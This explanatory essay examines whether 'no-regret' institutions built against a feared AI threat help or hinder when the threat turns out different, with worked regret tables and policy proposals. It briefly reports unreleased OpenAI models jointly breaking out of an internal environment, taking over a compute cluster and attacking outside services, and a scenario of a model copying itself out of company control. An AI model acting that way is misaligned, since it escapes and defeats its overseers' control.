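# Do institutions built against a feared technology help or hinder when the threat turns out different?

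## What "no-regret" means and how a threat can turn out different

In risk policy, a no-regret measure is one whose benefits exceed its costs even if the feared threat never comes. Mending leaky water mains is a standard example from climate policy, because it helps in a drought and saves water even without one. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the idea to rules and institutions. Since 2023, governments have written rules for advanced AI and set up bodies to test it, while experts still disagree about what the main danger is. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) urge governments to build such capacity before the danger is clear. One research question in RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* is which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk appears.

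Anyone who builds an institution against a danger has a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the danger is, how it arises, how likely and severe it is, and what would stop it. Suppose a ministry believes the danger from AI is a chatbot that coaches an amateur through making a pathogen. It will hire biologists and write rules about biological questions. If the danger turns out to be AI agents that break into hospital networks, some of what the ministry built will still be useful, some will be useless, and some may get in the way. Whether such institutions help or hinder on balance is mostly an empirical question, but writers use "no-regret" in several conflicting senses, which need to be distinguished before looking at the evidence.

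### Where the phrase comes from

On 30 January 1989, US Secretary of State James Baker spoke to the newly formed Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The Los Angeles Times reported in *40-Nation Environmental Panel* that Baker said the world probably could not safely wait for certainty, and that the first steps should be justified on their own merits while the science developed. Energy efficiency was the model case because it would cut carbon dioxide emissions and dependence on foreign oil. *Jan 30, 1989*, a post on a climate history site, links the label "no regrets" to this speech and explains it as doing "things that we would do anyway". Gray and Rivkin (1991), in *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy*, set out the Bush administration's international environmental proposals under that name.

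Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, said efficiency was critically important but would not be enough by itself. Fossil fuels supplied 80 to 85 percent of the world's energy, and the hard decisions were about whether to give them up. So "no-regret" could mean doing at least what is worth doing regardless of the threat, or doing nothing more than that. A list limited to such measures may well leave out whatever would stop the threat. According to the same history post, the administration later threatened to stay away from the Rio summit if the agreement there included targets and timetables for cutting emissions.

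The IPCC later gave the term a strict economic meaning. *No Regrets Options*, part of its Third Assessment Report, defines a no-regret option as an emissions cut with a negative net cost. By convention, the climate damage it avoids does not count as a benefit, so the measure has to pay for itself on other grounds. Because people would otherwise have taken such options already, the IPCC says they exist only where markets or institutions fail, for instance where people lack information or face misleading prices. Models that assume an efficient economy therefore contain no such options, and every cut costs something. Studies that start from actual practice in particular industries do find them, because they assume there is waste to remove.

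The same argument applies to public institutions. Anyone who claims that a testing laboratory would be worth funding even without a pressing threat should explain why the government has not built one. There may be a good explanation, such as that laboratories don't win elections, but the same obstacle may also leave the laboratory short of money once it exists. Some measures also look no-regret only because their costs were not fully counted. The IPCC (2007) warned that costing studies had usually left out some of the external costs and the costs of putting a policy into effect.

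Writers on adaptation, which means coping with climate change rather than preventing it, use "no-regret" more loosely, a difference explained in *No Regrets Options*, in the *Encyclopedia of Global Warming and Climate Change* (2012). They apply it to measures that bring net benefits across the whole range of possible climates, including no change. *Identifying Adaptation Options* (2007), guidance from the UK Climate Impacts Programme (UKCIP), adds the term "low-regret" for measures that cost relatively little and whose benefits may be large but come mainly if the climate changes as projected. Extra drainage capacity in a new housing estate is an example. More generally, a low-regret measure costs little if the feared threat never comes, though it may not pay for itself. The economist Robin Hanson asks for much the same thing in *Foom Liability*, a proposal about AI that might suddenly improve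 itself beyond control: policies that bring big benefits if that risk is high and impose low costs if it is low.

Ranger, Millner and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptation in the UK*, define no-regret options more carefully than most. Such options bring benefits in any climate scenario and do not limit later flexibility, but they may still cost money and crowd out other investments; "no-regrets", they add, "does not necessarily mean desirable". The flexibility condition guards against lock-in, where an early assumption is hard to change because laws, budgets, jobs or habits depend on it. The IPCC had mentioned a similar, broader definition and noted that the literature on cutting emissions had not adopted it. For institutions, the flexibility condition is probably the most important. Hallegatte's *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009) treats reversibility as a separate virtue,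 which seems right because a body that a government can close cheaply is reversible whether or not it brings any benefit.

Both UKCIP and Ranger and colleagues count capacity building (skills, knowledge, information) among the no-regret measures. Advocates of general preparation for AI need this classification to hold for their case too. It is plausible for climate because a flood-warning service can deal with floods now, whatever the climate does later, and much of Ranger and colleagues' list consists of measures against present-day weather. An agency created to deal with something unprecedented has no such everyday work unless someone finds it some.

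### Regret as a number

The older, mathematical sense of "regret" comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed the rule now called minimax regret. In this sense, regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss the best available choice would have produced, judged once the outcome is known. To apply the rule, one calculates each option's regret in every possible state of the world, then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

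The rule doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability. That is a large part of its appeal under what Ranger and colleagues call deep uncertainty, where it is difficult or impossible to quantify how likely the alternatives are. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) gives the more practical reason that the rule suits elected decision-makers, who may have to justify a choice afterwards.

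The two senses are easy to confuse. A no-regret measure in the climate sense only has to be better than doing nothing. Savage's regret sets a much harder standard because it compares a choice with the best one that could have been made.

### How a threat can differ, and what can misfit

The simplest possibility is that the threat never comes. The regret from building the institution is then its cost minus the value of its everyday use. This case can be hard to recognise, because an inspectorate would have the same accident record whether it prevented every accident or there were none to prevent.

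The threat may instead take a different form or be more or less severe than expected. A storm surge may be a metre higher than the wall, or the dangerous chatbot may be a small free model when people were watching the large commercial ones. Designs that specify a number or name a target are the most exposed to such changes.

A different threat may also come instead, as when the region prepares for floods and gets a drought. The flood engineers may be little help, but drought is at least a known problem, and someone in government has probably thought about it.

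Finally, the technology sometimes does a kind of harm that nobody anticipated. Early motoring laws dealt with collisions and frightened horses, but their drafters did not have lead in petrol in mind. In such a case, no neighbouring department has a plan, and much depends on whether anyone is collecting information that would reveal the harm. The boundaries between these possibilities are blurry and depend partly on how narrowly the planners first defined the threat.

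The parts of an institution can also differ in how well they fit a new threat. UKCIP divides capacity into information, organisations and governance, but a finer division into information, staff, legal powers, rules and stockpiles is more useful for the cases that follow. Consider the ministry that feared a chatbot coaching people on pathogens and instead faced break-ins to hospital networks. Its biologists cannot audit a hospital network, but staff who know how to run controlled tests on AI models can still use that skill. A power to demand information about any serious risk from AI covers both dangers, while a power to demand the results of biological tests covers only the first. The rule requiring developers to screen biology questions still costs money, and a rule that no longer serves its purpose can do worse harm than that. A stockpile of masks helps against many diseases, unlike a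 stockpile of a single vaccine.

General capacity here means the staff, information, legal authority and working relationships that officials can use against many threats. An institution's carry-over is the share of its value that survives when the threat differs from the one it was built for. General capacity may not have high carry-over, even though its definition suggests it would, because a general staff can acquire habits suited to one threat.

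### A worked example

In this example, the ministry can do nothing, build general capacity, or build a body devoted to the pathogen threat. The table shows invented total losses for each choice in three possible worlds, including the cost of the institution, with the regret in brackets.

| Option | Feared threat | Different threat | No threat | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 (80) | 100 (40) | 0 (0) | 80 |
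| General capacity | 60 (40) | 60 (0) | 5 (5) | 40 |
| Threat-specific body | 20 (0) | 110 (50) | 10 (10) | 50 |

If the feared threat comes, the smallest available loss is 20, so the regret is 100 − 20 = 80 for doing nothing and 60 − 20 = 40 for general capacity. If a different threat comes, the smallest loss is 60, so the specific body's regret is 110 − 60 = 50. If nothing comes, the smallest loss is 0, so each option's regret equals its loss. General capacity has the smallest worst-case regret, 40, so it is the choice under Savage's rule.

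It is still not a no-regret measure in the strict sense, because in the quiet world the ministry spends 5 and gets no benefit. "Low-regret" is more accurate. The two senses of the word also differ here. A measure that reduced the loss by one unit in all three worlds would be strictly no-regret, but a ministry that adopted only that measure would still have a regret of 79 if the feared threat arrived.

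Now suppose that general capacity handles the feared threat a bit worse than the ministry hoped, with a loss of 75 instead of the table's 60. Its regret in that world rises to 55, which becomes its worst regret. The threat-specific body's worst regret is still 50, so it is now the better choice by this rule. The choice switches when general capacity's loss in that world passes 70. (Under a more pessimistic rule based only on each option's worst loss, general capacity would still be the best choice, at 75 against 100 and 110.) An advocate of general preparation therefore has to show that it is reasonably good against the feared threat, as well as adaptable.

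The specific body's loss of 110 against the different threat is 10 more than the loss from doing nothing. The extra 10 is the harm from the misfit. Perhaps the body tied up the few people who understood AI, or its clean test results reassured everyone. If it had merely been useless against the different threat, with a loss of 100, its worst regret would have been 40, tying it with general capacity in the original table. General capacity's value carries over fully, since it reduces the loss by 40 against either threat, whereas the specific body reduces the loss by 80 against the feared threat but adds 10 against the different one.

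Awkwardly, adding an option nobody would pick can change which option wins under this rule. Suppose the original table also included a crash programme with losses of 5, 120 and 30. Its worst regret is 60, so the ministry rejects it. But the smallest loss under the feared threat is now 5, which raises general capacity's worst regret to 55, while the specific body's stays at 50. Under the rule, the ministry should now build the specific body, even though the only change is that it considered and rejected another option.

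Savage came to think poorly of these rules. Parmigiani (1992) recounts in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* that Savage originally called the worst-loss rule "ultrapessimistic" but exempted the regret version. Parmigiani disputes that exemption. In his 1971 preface to the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), Savage counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics and argued for personal probabilities instead.

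The best choice depends on how likely each threat is. If the quiet world has a probability of one half and the two threats split the rest evenly, the expected losses in the original table are 50 for doing nothing, 32.5 for general capacity and 37.5 for the specific body. If the feared threat instead has a probability of 40 percent and the different one 10 percent, the specific body's expected loss drops to 24 and the other two don't change, so a ministry with good reason to trust its threat model should act on it.

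All these numbers are illustrative, and a small change to one of them reversed the result. No historical case can supply the whole table, because we can't see what the same threat would have done to a government that had prepared differently. Past cases can offer some evidence on how much of an institution built for one danger proved useful against another, and how often such institutions made matters worse.

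## The case that general preparation pays whatever happens

Two groups of writers argue that governments should prepare for AI in ways that will be worth doing however the technology turns out. One group wants the state to have the staff, information and legal authority to regulate AI competently if it ever has to. The other focuses more on likely targets of attack, such as hospitals and power grids, and wants these to withstand attacks whether or not AI is involved. The two groups agree on a good deal, but their proposals would leave governments with quite different amounts of power.

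### Governments that are ready to regulate

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a strategy they call "radical optionality", in which governments hold off on restrictive rules for now but build the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They think leaving AI to the market makes sense only to someone who doubts that AI will become very powerful, since hardly anybody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. They also think writing strict rules in advance requires more foresight than governments have usually shown. Their example is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to regulate home taping but was made mostly obsolete almost at once by the personal computer.

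In the web version of their essay, Winter and Bullock start from five assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will build "transformative" AI, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, within ten years or so.
2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible governance.
3. Nobody can be confident how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
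4. It will have military as well as civilian uses, so governments will eventually have to govern it to some degree.
5. Building the institutions takes years, so a government that waits for the uncertainty to clear may run out of time.

The argument needs most of these assumptions. If a government knew what was coming, it could write the right rules today, and if it could build a competent agency in a month, it could wait. The assumption about benefits matters least. It helps explain why Winter and Bullock oppose restrictions now, but a pessimist could reject it and still want a competent regulator, and the longer version of the essay omits it.

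The case depends most on the possibility of transformative AI. Winter and Bullock concede that their policies would be mostly redundant if progress stalled and such systems were clearly not on the way. So "whatever happens" covers many ways powerful AI might arrive and many kinds of harm it might do, but not a future where it never arrives.

Most of their measures are about information. They would revive something like a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which the government dropped after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The rule would have required companies building the most advanced systems to report the results of their internal safety tests and how they protected their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Winter and Bullock estimate that the total burden would be about five companies each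 sending one email every few months.

Whistleblower protection would cover employees who warn the government about a serious danger, even if their company has broken no law. California's AI transparency law protects only staff whose job involves catastrophic risk. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They say releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal and might have done a lot of damage.

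They also want governments to hire more experts than today's rules require, to keep a reserve for emergencies, and to test models both directly and through independent organisations. In the US this would start with a legal mandate and proper funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. They want agencies rather than legislatures to define which models a rule covers. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run cost less than $6 million. An agency could have revised the threshold fairly quickly, while the legislature would have had to pass a new bill.

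Winter and Bullock expect all this to place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and the strategy is radical because Winter and Bullock would have them pay an almost unlimited amount.

Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, makes the same case for a smaller sum in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (July 2026). Watney sees "essentially no downside" to a well-funded CAISI, at about $84 million a year, whichever AI future one expects, and compares it to buying a fire extinguisher without expecting a fire. One of Watney's examples shows how quickly expert advice can change. Two or three years ago, AI safety researchers mostly agreed that developers should train models on alignment research, so that models would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is the opposite, because the same material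 can teach a model how to evade the safeguards it describes. If a law had required this training, developers would now have to do something many researchers regard as a mistake.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, apply the idea to a specific worry, that AI systems will soon do most AI research themselves. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" such research. Fist and colleagues take pacing to mean setting thresholds for dangerous levels of automation and, if a company crosses one, encouraging it to shift people and computing power towards safety or towards spreading existing AI more widely. They aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm. They therefore ask that any preparation for it should

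- target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

The "or" in the third criterion lets in low-regret measures as well as no-regret ones.

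RAND's search for "no regret" investments is broader still. RAND reports finding, across several related questions, that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it comes. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend measures to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many choices as possible open for later leaders.

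### Hospitals, power grids and DNA orders

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think preparation for AI should focus more on society than on the regulator. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They disagree with the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release.

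Their main objection to such limits is that they depend on a single chokepoint. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent. The core techniques are widely known, and anyone can download and run open-weight models. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind the blog post, estimates that these models trail the best closed ones by only around eight months. If one technical advance makes powerful models cheap to train, a country that relied on the chokepoint has no other defence.

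Kapoor and Narayanan take their model from computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Governments did not ration access to computers. Automated tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim this was painless, since for a while 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. They expect AI to upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and they are most worried about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have the weakest defences.

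They would therefore fund AI-assisted test attacks on those systems and reward experts who report flaws in them. They treat biological weapons similarly. AI may make the necessary information easier to find, but an attacker still has to buy materials, get access to equipment and acquire practical skill. Governments can act at those later steps by tracking dangerous materials and improving the screening of DNA orders, in which companies that make DNA to order check who is buying and what the sequence could be used for. This check applies whether the attacker learned the method from a textbook or a chatbot.

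Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also from RAND, adds that most resilience measures work even if nobody knows who or what caused an incident. That is an advantage with AI, because investigators may need weeks to tell a criminal's AI agent from a company's misbehaving one. Jackson also says that better biosecurity would help against natural disease even if AI never produced a biological threat, and that many steps taken after the 11 September 2001 attacks proved useful against dangers unrelated to terrorism.

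### How much power to hold ready

On paper, the two programmes overlap. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the degree that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not causing the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Reporting rules and whistleblower protection barely count as extraordinary by that definition, and Kapoor and Narayanan say both sides of the debate want transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. They even regard voluntary testing before a model's release as a modest step that could give defenders more time.

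Winter and Bullock deliberately left emergency powers out of their proposals. They accept that a government might use control of AI to entrench itself or punish its opponents. The example they gave in April 2026 was the US government's dispute with Anthropic. They thought officials were using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company over a contract negotiation. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the same dispute as a warning.

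Winter and Bullock disagree with Kapoor and Narayanan about what the preparation is for. Winter and Bullock assume that governments will one day have to regulate the developers of powerful AI, and they want an agency with flexible authority ready in advance. Kapoor and Narayanan expect any attempt to contain AI at its source to need more and more control as the technology spreads, from licences for new models to bans on open-weight ones. They ask supporters of containment to say in advance where they would stop. Supporters of radical optionality will find that hard to answer, because their strategy deliberately leaves the decision for later. They could at least list the powers they would never want the agency to have, as Winter and Bullock begin to do with emergency powers.

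Which side is right depends partly on where the danger appears. If dangerous abilities reach freely available models within months, a regulator watching five American companies will miss much of the threat, and hospitals will need good defences anyway. But some dangers start inside a laboratory. Fist and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed internal environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Better defences at those services would have helped, but only someone able to see inside the company could have noticed the problem developing. According to Fist and colleagues, neither California's transparency law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose it.

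The US government could easily afford both CAISI and a national early-warning system for pathogens. Fist and colleagues recommend $84 million a year for the first and $80 million a year for the second.

### Which measures are no-regret and which are only cheap

Winter and Bullock defend their spending on expected value, which relies on probabilities, rather than on no-regret grounds. They say that even if the money for a measure had a 95 percent chance of being wasted, the stakes are so high that the other 5 percent would justify it many times over. A body that costs $84 million a year and has a 5 percent chance of doing some good breaks even when that good is worth $1.68 billion (84 million ÷ 0.05), which is small compared with what is at stake in an industrial revolution.

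However, the calculation leaves out the harm the body might do. If it also had a 5 percent chance of doing equally large damage, the expected benefit and harm would cancel out, leaving only the cost of the body itself. Winter and Bullock do tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures, and their earlier paper on misspecified rules is about this problem. But the size of the stakes can't settle whether the body is worth having, because higher stakes also make mistakes more harmful.

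The table gives a rough verdict on the main proposals by the strict test, in a world where advanced AI never becomes dangerous.

| Measure | Use if the danger never comes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Securing hospital and grid networks | Stops ordinary criminals | Probably no-regret |
| Early-warning system for pathogens | Detects natural outbreaks | Probably no-regret |
| Screening DNA orders | Stops misuse of biology without AI | Low-regret |
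| Whistleblower protection | Exposes other dangers at AI companies | Low-regret, perhaps no-regret |
| Reporting by developers | Little if AI stalls | Low-regret |
| AI testing centre | Tests and standards for everyday AI | Depends on its everyday work |
| More experts than current rules need | Little | Low-regret at best |
| Definitions that an agency can update | Keeps any AI rule current | Cheap, but shifts power to agencies |
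| Tighter export controls on AI chips | Helps only if a lead over China is worth having | Neither, on safety grounds alone |

Securing hospital networks is the clearest example of preparation that is worthwhile whatever happens, because criminals already attack hospitals. But this is true only up to a point, since each further round of security costs more and stops less. Some of the most useful protection is also expensive. Jackson recommends that power companies and other operators keep the ability to run their systems without AI, but admits that maintaining old or manual methods alongside new ones has real costs. If AI turned out to be reliable, most of that money would have been wasted.

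DNA screening is a less obvious case. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that it helps whether or not AI is the source of a biological attack. But if nobody attempts an attack, its benefits are small, and legitimate researchers still have to put up with the checks. So screening is useful against attacks from different sources, which isn't the same as being no-regret. It is also partly a chokepoint, because it works only while attackers have to buy DNA from companies that check. And while resilience spares AI companies, it leaves the work to others. Fist and colleagues, for example, ask Congress to make screening compulsory, which would restrict firms that aren't responsible for the harm.

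Reporting rules are cheap, though they probably cost more than sending an email, because somebody has to run the tests, write up the results and decide what is safe to send. Winter and Bullock note that OpenAI and Anthropic did not object to the idea, but asked for changes to what the rule required and how often, and stressed that the government must store the information securely. The burden still looks small for companies of that size. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that audits would cost more.

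Watney's claim about CAISI is mostly about its low price, since $84 million is a tiny part of the US budget. That makes the centre low-regret. To be no-regret, it would need to do enough ordinary work, such as testing the AI products that government departments buy, to be worth the money even if AI improved no further. That seems achievable, but it depends on how the staff spend their time. The price also depends on the threat. Fist and colleagues call the $84 million, which would pay for 184 staff, a minimum because responding to automated AI research would probably take far more.

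Their list of 23 also includes items that are "low-regret" only for people with particular aims. Among the 23 are tighter controls on exports of AI chips and the machines that make them, a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing, and a larger electricity supply. More electricity would be useful in almost any future. The verifiable data centre would be useful mainly if governments or companies wanted to make agreements and check that the others were keeping them. The export controls would cost chip companies sales from the first day, and a government would adopt them only if it also wanted to stay ahead of China.

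### The hammer and the nails

Libertarians have a different worry, which dollar costs don't capture. Once a government creates an agency of AI experts with authority to act, its officials may start to see too many problems as reasons to use that authority. They may then act too soon or for bad reasons.

In a short restatement of the case, Bullock (2026) concedes that there is no guarantee against abuse and that people will disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. Bullock replies that AI companies should want a capable regulator too, because if AI advances quickly and the public suddenly demands action, they will be better off with a government that can regulate competently and narrowly than with one that has to improvise. The longer essay adds that the listed measures are mostly ways of learning things, which are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise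 whoever uses them.

The word "optionality" can make the objection look weaker than it is, because a financial option is never worth less than nothing. Its holder can decline to use it, but governments sometimes act when they should hold back. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI is about to cause a disaster, that a crackdown would then prevent 100 units of harm, and that a needless crackdown does 40 units of harm. If a regulator always acts on a real danger, and acts needlessly with probability *f* when there is none, the expected gain is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 40 × *f*, or 20 − 32*f*, which is positive as long as *f* is below 62.5 percent. If the regulator also misses half of the real dangers, the expected gain is 10 − 32*f*, which falls to zero when *f* is about 31 percent.

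These invented figures compare the regulator with a government that does nothing, but Bullock argues that an unprepared government will still act. If it misses half the real dangers and cracks down needlessly half the time, its expected result is 10 − 16 = −6. A prepared regulator who cracks down needlessly just as often but catches every real danger gets 20 − 16 = 4. So the two sides disagree on two factual questions: whether expertise makes officials more or less likely to act needlessly, and whether governments would act in a crisis anyway.

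Bullock has some historical support on the second question. Watney points out that US policy tends to stay the same for years and then change suddenly. Congress passed the Patriot Act and created the Department of Homeland Security after the 2001 attacks, and the launch of Sputnik led within a year to NASA and a large education law. Fist and colleagues fear that an AI scare would produce something crude, such as a ban on data centres. But none of this shows that expert agencies make crisis laws better. An agency that has spent years studying one danger may well persuade legislators that it is the cause of a crisis when it isn't.

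### Why so little of it exists

Supporters disagree about why governments haven't already adopted these measures. Watney blames inertia, competing priorities and a lack of public interest, all of which a skilled campaigner could overcome. Kapoor and Narayanan see a more fundamental problem, which is that resilience needs Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and local offices to follow instructions, and the US government is bad at organizing such efforts. An order to a few AI companies is easier and needs only the president. It also appeals morally because it makes the companies pay for risks they created.

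Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention, such as testing a model before release and withholding it if the safeguards are not good enough. They say much less about what companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would do together if prevention failed. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself. These parties have not agreed who should be told, who would act first or what each would expect of the others, so they would have to work this out during the emergency.

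Mengesha argues that this gap persists because readiness is a public good. Everyone gains a little from it, while the burden falls on the few who must slow down, narrow what they release or pay for capacity that sits idle. Each company does better if the others bear that burden. Companies also gain from staying vague, since a published promise to stop at a certain point weakens their bargaining position with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they didn't know exactly how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

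CAISI's supporters need to win only one budget fight if Watney is right, but they will have to keep winning them if Mengesha is right, because the incentives that kept the money away will remain after the first success. Mengesha also expects existing capacity to decay without steady funding and skilled staff, until systems meant to give early warning become occasional check-ins that no longer provide it.

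Mengesha's remedy is a public register of responses. An authority would write a set of scenarios, and companies and agencies would file plans in advance that set out what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Reviewers would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A basic version would be cheap because it needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. It could still do harm if the scenarios were too narrow, or if companies filed plans they could not carry out and officials mistook the paperwork for readiness.

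## The case that early institutions do harm, and the case that general ones are too weak

Some critics of general preparation fear that governments will act on an early guess about AI and then be unable to drop it. Others fear that a well-informed agency will understand a disaster as it happens but have no power to stop it.

### Acting on the first guess

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, puts the chance of superintelligent AI within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent, yet opposes most early attempts to regulate it. In *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), Ball argues that all policy involves guessing about the future, so a new rule fixes in place "assumptions made by specific people at a specific time and place". These assumptions often prove wrong in ways that were hard to foresee. Ball expects this to happen even more with AI, and concludes that governments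 should be more careful about regulating AI than other technologies.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ball in September 2025, sums up the worry as legislators choosing the wrong problem, the wrong tools and the wrong institutions. They might focus on rogue AI when the real danger is a few companies becoming too powerful. They might use a compute threshold, which triggers legal requirements when training a model takes a given amount of computation, when regulating companies would work better. And they might give the job to a body that the AI industry comes to control.

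Ball's example is open-weight models. Ball thinks an AI company worth $50 trillion would have far too much power over everyone else, and that freely available models might be the best check on it. A government worried about bioweapons could restrict those models and so help create a concentration of power it had not considered. Ball admits that open models may turn out to be a terrible idea. This uncertainty is part of the argument, because a legislature voting today would have to decide without knowing.

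Ball's record on California's AI bills shows how the approach works in practice. In 2024 Ball suspected that AI models would soon pose new biological and cyber risks, but opposed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, because the timing and nature of the threat were too uncertain. Ball also said publicly that models able to reflect on their work, catch their own mistakes and backtrack would change this assessment. OpenAI's o1 model could do this, and a year later Ball supported SB 53, the successor bill. Waiting seems to have done California no great harm, but the approach depends on the warning sign appearing well before the damage, which nobody can guarantee.

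Ball supports some early action. When critics called the Action Plan a "no regrets" document that avoided hard choices, Ball replied that "no regrets" was the right posture for now. In the interview, Ball also favoured safety measures that would be useful now. For example, preventing a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal teenager takes much the same technical work as preventing it from helping to make a weapon. The lock-in objection applies to rules that impose real burdens and make sense only if a particular forecast is right.

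### Why a bad rule can last

Some of the difficulty is legal. A legislature can change a definition in a statute only by passing another statute, and Winter and Bullock note that only 27 of Congress's bills became law in 2023. They also cite the EU's AI Act, which lets officials update a good deal but attaches certain duties to models rather than to the companies that make them. It is now often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has made a new one and so takes on all those duties.

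Budgets and habits have a similar effect. Ball describes federal agencies that had payroll money left over after cutting staff. AI could have done some of the work, but it came under the IT budget, and the agencies couldn't move the money there. Ball also says that young government staff use chatbots on their personal accounts because freedom of information laws, which weren't meant to keep AI out of government offices, could turn their questions into public records.

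Inspectors, consultants and compliance staff also depend on a rule for their jobs. A company that has already paid to comply may come to like the rule, since any new competitor will have to pay as well.

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson calls a process path-dependent when each step in one direction makes further steps that way more attractive relative to turning back. People spend money and effort setting up an arrangement, learn to work within it and coordinate with others who have done the same. Pierson thought politics especially prone to this. Competition can eventually drive a bad product off the market, but no similar process reliably removes a bad law, and politicians who face an election soon have little reason to accept the immediate drawbacks of a reform that helps later.

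Lock-in can happen even when everyone acts sensibly. Suppose that a better rule would bring benefits worth 50 over the period a legislature plans for. Switching costs 10 in the first year, and 10 more for every further year that companies and officials spend adapting to the old rule. In the second year switching costs 20, so it is worth doing. By the sixth year it costs 60, so a legislature that weighs the costs and benefits correctly will keep the old rule, even though that rule is no better than it was.

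To control exports of powerful computers, the US government in 1991 defined a "supercomputer" as any machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials could change this limit fairly easily, and they raised it repeatedly as ordinary computers got faster, including three times in 2000 alone, when it reached 85,000 million. But by the late 1990s anyone could link many cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could work. The government kept this way of measuring until 2006. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an earlier paper by Winter and Bullock, counts nearly seven years in which the controls bore no significant relation to their purpose.

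Some mistakes do get fixed quickly. In 2011 Nevada passed the first US law on driverless cars, with a definition so broad that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature soon replaced it with a better one, probably because the mistake would have kept most new models off the road, which made it obvious and hurt companies that could complain effectively. An outdated rule that only wastes some money or fails to catch something may not prompt such complaints.

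### A law for digital tape

Legislators often can't write a rule about the thing they care about, so they use a proxy that is easier to measure, such as a speed limit for safe driving. A rule is misspecified when its proxy no longer tracks its purpose, so that it covers too much or too little. In Ball's example, if companies that screen DNA orders check only those longer than 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), an attacker can order many pieces of 49 and join them together.

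Winter and Bullock's main example of a rule that covered too little is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Record companies had argued for years that home taping was illegal, and manufacturers of recording equipment had defended it. Congress compromised by letting consumers copy as much music as they liked, but including a royalty in the price of any equipment that made digital copies. Congress also wanted the equipment to block digital copies of digital copies.

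Congress expected digital audio tape to become the standard way to record music at home, and drafted the law in great detail around that expectation. The royalty applied to a "digital audio recording device", which had to be able to copy a "digital musical recording". The definition of such a recording left out anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, which excluded every computer hard drive.

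Digital tape never became a household product. People began to keep music on their computers instead, and a company released the Rio, an early portable MP3 player. The record industry's trade association sued because the Rio's manufacturer had not met the Act's requirements. The federal appeals court ruled that the Rio was not a "digital audio recording device", because it took its music only from a hard drive and music on a hard drive was not a "digital musical recording". Any manufacturer could now escape the Act by passing the music through a computer first, and the court accepted that its decision would "effectively eviscerate" the law. It still rejected the industry's more inventive readings because the Act's wording was plain. According to Winter and Bullock, the Act was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it.

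The threat had hardly changed, since people were still making perfect digital copies of music without paying, as Congress had feared. But they were using different equipment, and that alone meant the Act barely applied. Winter and Bullock think the Rio and later the iPod might well have come under the royalty scheme if the Act had not made an exception for computers.

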